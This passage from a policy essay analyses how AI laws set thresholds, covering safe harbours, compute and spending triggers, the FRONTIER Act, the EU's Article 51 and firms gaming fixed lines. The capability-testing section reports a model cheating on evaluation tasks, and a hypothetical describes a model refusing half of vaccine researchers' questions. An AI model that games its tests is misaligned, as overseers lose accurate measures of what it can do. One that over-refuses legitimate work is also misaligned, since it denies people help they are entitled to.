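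A safe harbour puts a precise rule inside a wider duty. A traffic law could require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed and accept anything up to 50 mph on a dry motorway as reasonable. Drivers could still go at 65, but they would have to be ready to justify it. European technical standards can work similarly. Schuett and colleagues explain that the law presumes a firm complies if it follows a technical standard from an officially appointed body. They add that a regulator can reserve the power to decide whether a technical standard should carry this presumption, in case industry dominates the body that wrote it. For AI, a start-up could follow a list of approved tests and safeguards, while a large developer could use a better method and justify it.

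A legislature can also back up precise rules with an open standard to catch people who evade them. David Weisbach, who helped develop the bank-capital model described earlier, made this argument for tax law in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Kaplow's cost model suggests that drafters should spend little effort on rare transactions, but a rare transaction that a tax rule treats too generously will not stay rare, because advisers will find it and sell it to their clients. Drafters then have to write a new rule for it, and another for whatever the advisers find next, until the tax code is enormously complicated. A general standard that lets officials disregard transactions designed to exploit the wording makes looking for them less rewarding, so the main rules can stay fairly simple.

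An AI statute might face the same problem if it covered only single training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A developer could train two models with 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP each and run them as one system. An anti-avoidance clause could let the regulator add together any runs the developer had split mainly to stay below the threshold, so the drafter would not need to list every way of splitting them.

But the clause would be harder to apply than its tax equivalent, because an artificial tax scheme often has no purpose except to save tax, whereas developers have good commercial reasons to use less computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A court could not easily tell whether a developer had built such a model to avoid the law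 or to save money. The clause should therefore cover splitting and misreporting, but not real efficiency gains.

### Deciding scope by company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose deciding whom a frontier law covers with a threshold based on the company instead of a model's training compute. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The spending figure is a rule, but the definition of qualifying research is closer to a standard because it depends partly on whether the work has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with broad, roughly human-level abilities.

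They argue that leading companies and their spending change more slowly than models do. A legislator with little technical knowledge can also follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods. The threshold would cover perhaps five to ten American firms and exclude start-ups.

A company threshold also suits dangers that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an algorithmic secret, or an employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. A highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge might work alongside a weaker model that has some. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A pill, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory.

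They reject dangerous capabilities as the trigger for coverage partly because developers would have a reason not to look for such capabilities if finding one brought them under the law. A developer already covered because of its spending gains less from staying ignorant.

The company threshold could miss a dangerous model built on a small budget. A company that spent $200 million on a specialised biological model would escape the sample clause. President Biden's 2023 order had a separate and much lower compute threshold for such models, and legislators could keep a similar one alongside the company threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal allows this, since they want to reduce the role of model-based rules without abolishing them. They also take no position on what a covered company should have to do, so legislators could combine their proposal with a duty of reasonable care, a list of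 precise rules, or both.

### ARI's blueprint

ARI would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework on five subjects: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Developers would write their own thresholds and responses, but a federal regulator would set minimum requirements for all frameworks.

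The regulator would revise the minimum on a fixed cycle, using industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could never lower the level of safety. If a developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator might require more of every developer in the next cycle. A developer may therefore keep quiet about a safeguard if publicity would make it compulsory, which is a version of the problem that Kotowski and colleagues found with bank capital. But a developer that has already paid for the safeguard may welcome a requirement that makes its rivals pay for it too.

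ARI proposes emergency orders for dangers that weren't foreseen when the minimum requirements were written. A senior official could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a further fixed period. The court could uphold the order only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI's proposal gives officials an open power, but sets fixed deadlines that limit how long they can use it on their own judgement.

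The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925) uses fixed thresholds mainly to decide which developers have which duties. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Unless Congress passes it first, the bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

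| Developer | Fixed threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register |
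| Very large frontier | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Have a licensed private verifier assess the adequacy of its safety work at least every six months |

Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that tying coverage to substantial research spending spares smaller innovators. But under the revenue thresholds, even a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned only $40 million would be an ordinary frontier developer and would not need a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, which has no revenue test, would cover it if it had spent over $1 billion in the previous year.

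The bill's most important open test is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Verifiers would use this test when assessing the very large developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also have to set minimum requirements for all safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

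Unlike a reasonably practicable duty, this test compares a model's total benefit with its total risk. A model might have $50 billion of expected benefits and $5 billion of expected catastrophic harm, which a $10 million safeguard would cut to $1 billion. The model would pass the bill's test without the safeguard, but a reasonably practicable duty would require it because it averts harm worth 400 times its cost.

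The bill's test is stricter in the opposite case. If a developer had taken every practicable precaution and its model still carried $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm for $1 billion of benefits, the model would fail that test, but the reasonably practicable duty alone might allow it. So a law could sensibly use both tests, requiring every worthwhile safeguard and then requiring that the model's benefits justify the remaining risk.

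The bill's emergency power would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90, with a new finding required for each renewal. The developer could request a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Both the bill and ARI's blueprint put a fixed time limit on an open power. But the developer has to start the challenge under the bill, whereas ARI's blueprint requires the government to go to court within three days or let the order lapse.

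### What can go wrong with a combination

Combining the two forms can require work both to draft the rules and to interpret the open duty afterwards. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, lists tasks the bill gives the new Under Secretary, including licensing verifiers, defining substantial changes to models, reviewing the coverage thresholds, reading all the incident and risk reports, and advising on emergency orders. The trade group NetChoice called the auditing regime in an earlier draft of the bill aggressive and said it could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

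The extra drafting is worthwhile only if the rules prevent enough disputes. In the earlier invented example, a rule cost $18 million more to draft than a standard and saved $1.5 million on each decision. Suppose an agency adds rules of that kind to an open duty, and they settle 15 of the 20 decisions that developers make each year. The rules save $22.5 million a year and recover the extra drafting cost in about ten months. If they settle only two decisions a year, they save $3 million and take six years to recover it, by which time they are probably out of date. An agency should therefore begin with rules for the questions that come up most often.

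Safe harbours carry a different danger, because developers may do no more than these require. Suppose a safe harbour accepts a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests, and a filter that stops 99% soon becomes available for $1 million. The wider duty would normally require the new filter, but a developer inside the safe harbour could keep using the old one.

A legislature can reduce this danger by giving each safe harbour an expiry date, or by withdrawing protection from a developer that knew about a risk the approved measures did not address. Either change makes the safe harbour less certain, and certainty is most of its value. A 12-month guarantee might be a reasonable compromise, since it would let a developer plan its next release without protecting the same filter for years. ARI's blueprint avoids the problem by offering no safe harbour, so no examination result would protect a developer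 from liability. Omitting a safe harbour is easier to defend in a law that covers only companies spending $100 million a year on training than in one that also covers start-ups.

Because ARI's minimum can only rise, a regulator couldn't fully correct a requirement that was too strict or measured the wrong thing. ARI would partly address this by letting the regulator relax a technical requirement when better science allowed it, provided the public's margin of safety did not shrink. A developer could then replace an old filter with a different method that protected people equally well.

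This answer works only if the regulator can measure safety separately from the method. Suppose the minimum requires a model to refuse 99% of dangerous biological questions, and meeting it makes the model refuse half of vaccine researchers' questions. A 97% requirement might be better for everyone, but it would almost certainly count as a smaller margin. ARI can reply that the scheme expires after nine years and that Congress could amend it sooner, but nine years is a long time in AI, and Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law.

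The FRONTIER Act restricts revision in the opposite direction. The Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so regulation can exempt developers but can't cover more of them. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model with 10^25 FLOP, only Congress could extend the law to it. Both proposals depend on knowing in advance which kind of mistake will need correcting. A regulator could correct both kinds if it were able to move the thresholds either way, and requiring stronger published evidence for any change that weakened protection would still make it hard for the regulator to give in to lobbying.

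## Whether a threshold can be measured and kept current

A regulator with the power to change a threshold still has to know when to change it. For a compute threshold, the regulator has to check whether training compute still indicates what a model can do, and whether those capabilities still indicate how much harm it might cause, because either relationship can weaken while the threshold stays the same.

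### From computing to capability to risk

Legislators use compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that experts often consider compute a better measure than the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or the training data, because it tracks performance most closely and is difficult to manipulate. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that European providers may have to notify the Commission while still planning a large model, because they allocate the computing in advance.

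A developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and can judge the risk only after deciding who will use it and with what safeguards. Even then, the risk can change while the model's capabilities stay the same. For example, a model that finds flaws in a widely used program is much more dangerous before the program's owner fixes them.

Errors in the two steps add up. Suppose that 80% of the models above a compute threshold have a worrying capability, and that half of those are dangerous given their users and safeguards. Of every ten models the threshold covers, four are dangerous, four have the capability but are not dangerous, and two lack the capability. A capability test would exempt only the last two. Exempting the other four harmless models would require a risk assessment, which is even harder to do.

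### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep reducing the computing needed for the same performance by improving their training methods and data. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model equal to one that took 10^26 FLOP to train needs about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the equal model needs about 2.8 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

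Researchers disagree widely about how fast the computing needed to train a language model to a given level is falling. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that it had fallen about 3x a year, and gave a higher estimate in December 2025. That same month Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in what he described as a quick analysis, estimated 16x to 60x a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

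Scher measured how fast later models matched the scores of earlier ones. Catching up is easier than leading, because a later developer can train on a stronger model's answers. Developers may also tune their models to do well on popular tests. His figures may therefore overstate how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, but they show how uncertain the rate is. The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

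| Yearly fall in computing needed | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even within one company, a more capable model can use less training compute than a weaker one. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released six months earlier. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures. If the estimate is right, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5.

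A compute threshold can also become too broad over time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to cross it, and many of the models it covers are no longer near the frontier. How a regulator should adjust the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 aimed to cover models at least as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. A regulator with that aim has to keep lowering the number as training becomes more efficient. The 10^26 figure in President Biden's executive order was partly meant to cover models more advanced than any that existed, since the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less. A regulator with that aim has to raise the number whenever the leading developers train a model with more compute than before.

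The EU's AI Act does not make clear which of these aims should prevail. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising it as the best models grow. But the article also gives "algorithmic improvements" as an example of a reason for change, which suggests lowering it. France and Germany want it raised to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the news service MLex. Someone worried about cheap but dangerous models could cite the same technical progress to argue for lowering it.

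A legislature that wanted the threshold to track a fixed level of ability could write the adjustment into the law, much as some tax codes link their brackets to inflation. For example, a statute could start at 10^26 operations and divide the threshold by three every year. If the computation needed to reach that ability fell by a factor of six each year, the threshold would be four times too high after two years, compared with 36 times too high without the adjustment. If it fell by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the adjusted threshold would be four times too low after two years. Developers could look up the threshold years in advance, but in either case it would be off by a factor of 16 after four years, so the law would still need a review.

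### Capability tests and scoring choices

More efficient training doesn't make a capability threshold outdated, because a model that acquires a skill with a tenth of the computing power still has the skill. But a model's measured capability depends on how testers run and score the test.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, it reported a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the lowest figure but covered under the other two.

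A drafter could specify how to count cheating, but both obvious rules have problems. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats constantly scores low and avoids the extra safeguards, even though getting round testers' instructions is a reason for more caution. If cheating counts as success, a model with modest skills could exceed 40 hours just because the testers left a flaw in their scoring program. A better clause might require testers to report cheating separately and apply the safeguards if the model either passed 40 hours without cheating or cheated in more than a stated share of its attempts.

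A model's score also depends on the software around it. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model got 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's features for managing the information the model works with. An 80% threshold would cover the model only if it was tested on the second set-up. These puzzles don't measure danger, but scores on tests of hacking or laboratory skill could depend on the set-up in the same way.

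ARC Prize treats the standard set-up as the fair comparison between developers. A law concerned with misuse should probably use the stronger set-up, because criminals will use whatever tools get the most out of a model. But those tools keep improving after release, so a model that passed the test in January might fail it in June even if the model hasn't changed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and the other systems it works with, and find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

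Regulators already face these difficulties. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October 2026 that advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate and that good evaluations needed much expertise and time. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies, along with guidance on how an external evaluation should work. Common guidance should reduce the differences between evaluators, but two evaluators will get the same answer only if the guidance covers choices as specific as how to treat cheating.

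### When a developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed

When test results are uncertain, AI companies often treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's framework has High and Critical levels for cyber risk. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and in September it placed Astra at that level. Also in September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) that places a model above one of the company's biological and chemical thresholds but below the next.

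These thresholds describe what a model could do or help somebody do, and no single test score can show whether a model has reached one. Staff have to weigh several test results, expert opinion and their own doubts. A policy that looks like a rule, such as "at Critical, apply these safeguards", works partly as a standard because someone has to judge whether the model is at Critical.

Letting a company treat a model as dangerous before it is sure can make people safer, since waiting for proof might delay safeguards until it is too late. But the company could also use that discretion to decide it is sure enough that a model isn't dangerous. An outsider can't easily tell whether the company based its decision on the evidence or on the launch date.

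A law could leave less room for this by saying how certain the developer must be. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 and a model scores 44, with a margin of error of 10 points either way. Under a plain threshold, the model has not crossed. If the law instead required the developer to show that the score is reliably below 50, the model would count as having crossed, because its true score could be as high as 54. The developer could run more tests, and if the model still scored 44 with a margin of only five points, its true score would be at most 49 and it would no longer count as having crossed. Halving the margin usually takes about four times as many test tasks. Requiring such proof would reward careful testing, whereas a plain threshold gives a developer with a score of 44 no reason to test further.

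Running more tasks reduces only random error. If one scoring method gives 11 hours and another gives 270, more tasks will make each estimate more precise but won't close the gap between them. The law, or a regulator with the power to write test protocols, has to choose the scoring method first.

### Who can change the number

Article 51 lets the Commission update the European threshold fairly directly by adopting a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that amends details of the main one. The European Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period.

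The Commission has moved slowly. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September, and Bertuzzi reported that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted the compute threshold revised. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. This order is strange, because those criteria should help determine what the threshold is meant to indicate.

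Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25. No delegated act appears to have changed it by December.

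The Commission changed a different threshold much faster, raising it tenfold within months. For its guidelines on which models count as general-purpose, it proposed a threshold of about 10^22 FLOP in an early 2025 working paper, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. The final guidelines, published that July, set the threshold at 10^23, which Epoch believed at least 201 models had reached, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not*. But the Commission made this change before the guidelines took effect, when no company had yet relied on the first figure. The guidelines also only state how the Commission interprets the Act, and a court could interpret the Act differently.

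California had not changed its threshold by December 2026 either. The yearly review under SB 53 produces only recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figure of 10^26 would have stayed in force until it acted. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which was fixed in the bill.

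Congress could give a federal agency the same job, but American agencies rarely change rules quickly. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an agency usually publishes its proposal, takes and answers public comments, publishes the final version and then waits at least 30 to 60 days. This takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. If the process took 18 months and efficiency improved 6x a year, a threshold that was right at the start would be about 15 times too high at the end.

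Agencies can sometimes skip rulemaking steps for good cause. The Commerce Department waived the normal 30-day wait in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline for the final rule.

Congress would have to say explicitly what the agency may decide. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of a quarter to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower weren't small. The court upheld the definition because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright* (2024), so the department would be more likely to lose today. An agency regulating AI that updated a compute threshold without clear permission would also risk losing in court. Even clear permission to change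 the number might not let the agency switch to a different measure.

For its export controls in the 1990s, the US government defined a supercomputer by its theoretical number of operations per second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the figure, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A compute threshold for AI could also stop being useful if developers got most of their improvements from something other than larger training runs.

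Another option is to define frontier models by how little regulators know about them. American chemicals law treats a substance as "new" if it is not on an official list of those that companies have made in the country. Under a similar AI law, a model would leave the frontier category once officials understood its capabilities and risks, so the category would change as their knowledge grew. But somebody would have to decide whether a new model was similar enough to a familiar one, and a developer could not be sure of the answer before training.

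### How the pace of change affects the best level of detail

Economists have studied how detailed a law should be when its subject keeps changing. Fon and Parisi (2007), in *On the optimal specificity of legal rules*, model the choice as a balance between the value of detail, its cost, the volume of litigation and the speed at which the law becomes obsolete. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, set out the mathematics in an earlier version. Leaving out a few variables, the lawmaker chooses a level of specificity, s, to get the largest possible value of:

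N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s)

- N is how often people apply the law.
- V is the law's value each time, which rises with detail and falls with the rate of obsolescence, ω.
- F is the cost of writing the law, which rises with detail.
- C is the cost of deciding each case, which falls with detail.

The lawmaker should add detail until the next piece costs as much to write as it is worth over all N applications, counting both better guidance and cheaper cases. Fon and Parisi assume that faster obsolescence (a higher ω) makes each extra piece of detail less valuable. The best level of detail therefore falls as ω rises and increases with N. When ω and N rise together, as in a booming area of law, the result depends on which effect is larger.

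Suppose a clause on pre-release tests costs $2 million to write and saves $100,000 per release in its first year (the figures are invented). With 20 releases a year, it saves $2 million in the first year. If its usefulness halves each year, its lifetime savings approach $4 million (2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on), so the clause is worth writing. With only five releases a year, the savings total $1 million, which is less than the clause cost to write. If the clause lost 90% of its usefulness each year, even 20 releases a year would save only about $2.2 million. These sums assume that an obsolete clause is merely useless. A clause that made developers run misleading tests would do harm, so the lawmaker should also count the cost of removing it.

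The working paper's evidence comes from European civil codes. The French code of 1804 had 194 provisions on property, written when the end of feudalism had left property law unsettled. The German code of 1900 had 442, written after the law had become more stable. Both codes had far fewer provisions on torts (civil wrongs such as negligent injury), with five in the French code and 30 in the German. Fon and Parisi link these low numbers to industrialisation, which kept changing the kinds of accident that happened.

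This evidence is suggestive but thin, and Fon and Parisi call it anecdotal. The number of provisions is a crude measure of detail, and the trend in contract law went the other way, from 387 provisions in France to 273 in Germany. Fon and Parisi attribute the drop to France's established commercial tradition and Germany's need to unify different regional systems. Many other theories would fit as well, because there are so few codes and the exception needs a separate explanation.

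In Fon and Parisi's model, a law should be less detailed when it is hard to amend, which supports keeping numbers out of statutes that only a legislature can change. The law should be more detailed when a specialised court applies it, because they assume that experts get more use out of detailed provisions. The same might be true of a specialised AI regulator.

A compute threshold doesn't fit the model very well. It is a single number that is easy to write and, if an agency has the power, easy to change, yet it becomes outdated faster than many long and specific rules because the amount of computing needed for a given capability keeps changing. A requirement to keep test records for five years, or to give two people separate keys to a model's weights, could stay useful through several generations of models. Lawmakers should therefore consider which facts each clause relies on and how quickly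 those facts change, rather than conclude from the pace of AI that every AI rule must be vague.

When the facts do change quickly, a lawmaker can also wait. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* treats imprecision as a form of flexibility and finds that delay is valuable in highly innovative fields because it lets lawmakers gather information. The less precise the law, the shorter the delay should be. For AI, this supports the order that Schuett and colleagues recommend, in which an open duty comes first and capability thresholds follow once testers have agreed on questions such as how to score cheating. The drawback is that developers would have only the open duty to follow in the meantime, and poor measurement weakens that duty too.

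### Whether an old threshold is good enough for deciding scope

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. They can reply that a threshold used only to determine who is covered has to identify models worth examining, early and with little effort, but doesn't have to measure danger accurately. Capability tests can then show which of those models need strong safeguards.

An invented example shows how accurate such a filter has to be. Suppose developers release 100 large models a year, ten of them have a dangerous capability, and a thorough examination costs $1 million per model. A threshold of 10^26 catches 20 models, including six of the dangerous ones. A threshold of 10^25 catches 60, including nine. Lowering the threshold costs an extra $40 million and finds three more dangerous models, at about $13 million each. That is worth the cost if finding a dangerous model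 prevents more than $13 million of expected harm, which seems likely for models that could contribute to a catastrophe.

A filter can therefore be useful even if it catches many harmless models, especially if providers can contest their classification, as they can in the EU. The Commission can also concentrate on the models that worry it most. For example, it sent its safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, although far more models may soon be above the threshold. Developers of harmless models still have to spend money on compliance, which is why France and Germany object, but that wasted money is the main harm when a threshold becomes outdated in this way.

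Missing dangerous models is much worse, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it learns that the model deserves attention. A regulator could look for such models by testing a few just below the threshold each year. If they did about as well as the models that originally justified the threshold, the regulator should lower it.

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, argues that rules should be more stable than they would be if lawmakers ignored past compliance, because firms must pay to adjust to a new rule and society gains only the improvement over what firms were already doing. Suppose existing safety tests prevent $8 million of harm a year, better tests would prevent $10 million, and switching would cost $3 million a year when spread over the new tests' expected life. Switching would prevent an extra $2 million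 of harm a year, for a net loss of $1 million. If the old tests became less effective and prevented only $4 million, switching would produce a net gain of $3 million a year.

This argument supports keeping an imperfect threshold when companies already comply with the duties that apply above it. It gives little support for keeping a threshold that has become too high, because the developers it wrongly excludes may have no relevant precautions. Covering them would then bring nearly the full benefit of the duties.

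The American state laws are more exposed to this problem than the European one, because their threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times higher and no official can designate a model below it. Even a company that the laws already cover could train its best new model with less than 10^26 FLOP, as the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 suggests. It would then not have to publish the report that California's SB 53 requires for each new frontier model.

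A legislature could close that gap by extending the duties to any model that performs at least as well, in the developer's own tests, as one of the developer's models above the threshold. This capability threshold would be easier to apply than one set at 40 hours or 80%, because the developer would run both models on the same tasks, with the same tools and treatment of cheating. Many of the choices that make an absolute score unreliable would therefore affect both results alike.

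## How firms behave near a fixed line and under an uncertain duty

A developer might also keep a model below 10^26 FLOP to avoid the duties that apply above it. Lawyers have long expected people to respond to rules this way. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised students to look at the law from the view of a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Duncan Kennedy, a law professor at Harvard, used the same figure in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) to describe a drawback of precise rules. If a rule doesn't cover some harmful conduct, the bad man can "walk the line" and do that harm without breaking the rule. Under a standard he has no such line, so he has to worry that a court will condemn what he does.

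*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of an ordinance that bans noise above 100 decibels in residential streets after 10 p.m. A selfish reveller can lawfully play his stereo at 99 decibels by an open window, inches from a sleeping neighbour, although he could easily close the window or wear headphones. A ban on "unreasonable" noise would catch him, but it would also leave considerate people unsure whether they may play music at all, and some would play none.

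### Stopping just short of a number

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, which must, for example, set up a works council. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In one year they counted roughly 400 firms with 49 employees and only about 160 with 50. They estimated that the laws' cost to a firm was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Their main estimate of the loss to the French economy was 3.4% of GDP, which dropped to 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

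Some of those firms may have had more than 49 employees. Philippe Askenazy and colleagues reported in 2022 that the drop at 50 was much smaller in payroll records than in the firms' own tax declarations, which suggests that some firms under-reported their staff. An AI developer near a compute threshold could similarly under-report its compute by leaving out abandoned training runs or the computing it used to generate training data.

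Japan's fuel-economy rules show that large manufacturers respond to thresholds too. The targets get easier in steps as a car's weight rises, so a manufacturer whose car is slightly too light for the next step can comply by making it heavier. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee, in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), found that car weights clustered just above the steps. They estimated that manufacturers had made about 10% of vehicles heavier in response, by 110 kg on average. The added weight worked against the purpose of the rules because heavier cars burn more fuel, and it made the cars more dangerous to other people in a crash. An AI law that asked less of a "research preview" than of a full release would probably lead developers to release more models as research previews.

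Accounting research compares precise and loose standards more directly. Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe clients' attempts to manipulate reported earnings, and collected 515 cases. When an accounting standard was precise, managers tended to restructure a transaction until it met the numerical criteria. When the standard was vague, they tended to leave the transaction unchanged and argue for a favourable reading of the standard. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers had restructured a transaction under a precise standard or argued for a favourable reading of a vague one. The sample contains only attempts that auditors noticed, so it can't show which kind of standard led to more manipulation overall.

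Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis (2011) tested that in experiments where experienced finance executives had to decide how to report a lease. Executives who applied a less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively by keeping the lease off the balance sheet. This supports Kennedy's argument. But the case was hypothetical, with no bonus or share price at stake, and a real company would have had lawyers looking for a way round either standard.

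An example from the AI industry is Nvidia's response to the American export controls of October 2022. These restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded a limit on processing performance and could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, much the same chip with its data speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. This was legal, and the government did not rewrite the limits to cover the A800 until October 2023.

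### What AI developers have done and what they could do

Developers could respond to safety thresholds in several similar ways, and the public evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Behaviour | Status |
|---|---|
| Training a model just below a compute threshold to avoid a legal duty | Possible; no known case |
| Choosing tests or test methods that give a convenient score | Observed on public leaderboards; only possible for tests of dangerous capabilities |
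| Taking less care with a model because it is below a line | Observed for published documents; only possible for safeguards |
| Rewriting one's own threshold | Observed |

Developers also have commercial reasons to use less computing, so a regulator could show that a developer was avoiding the threshold only with evidence such as a planning document recording that staff chose a smaller training run because of the law.

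Developers have chosen convenient tests for marketing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tried 27 model variants on a popular ranking site before it released Llama 4. A developer trying to stay below a capability threshold would instead want the lowest score. Suppose a model's true score is 55, the threshold is 50, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single test has a 16% chance of putting the model below 50. If the developer runs five tests and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to 58%. A law could prevent this by making developers name their tests in advance and report every run.

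A developer can also get a low score by testing a model half-heartedly. Anthropic (2026) says in its record of safety policy changes that some of its early capability evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the effect was probably small, and nothing suggests that the omission was deliberate.

A fixed line may lead even well-meaning people to take less care below it. Korobkin argues that a clear rule can change people's idea of decent behaviour. If the noise limit is 100 decibels, considerate neighbours may conclude that 99 is polite. The effect can also be useful, because some people who used to play music at 110 will turn it down out of neighbourliness rather than fear of a fine. A capability threshold might likewise lead engineers to take more care above it and less below it.

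In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the system card it usually publishes for major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI published less documentation for a model below a line it had drawn itself, although it may have tested the model just as carefully.

### Anthropic's revised safety policy

The best-documented case of a company changing its own thresholds is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model reached a stated capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

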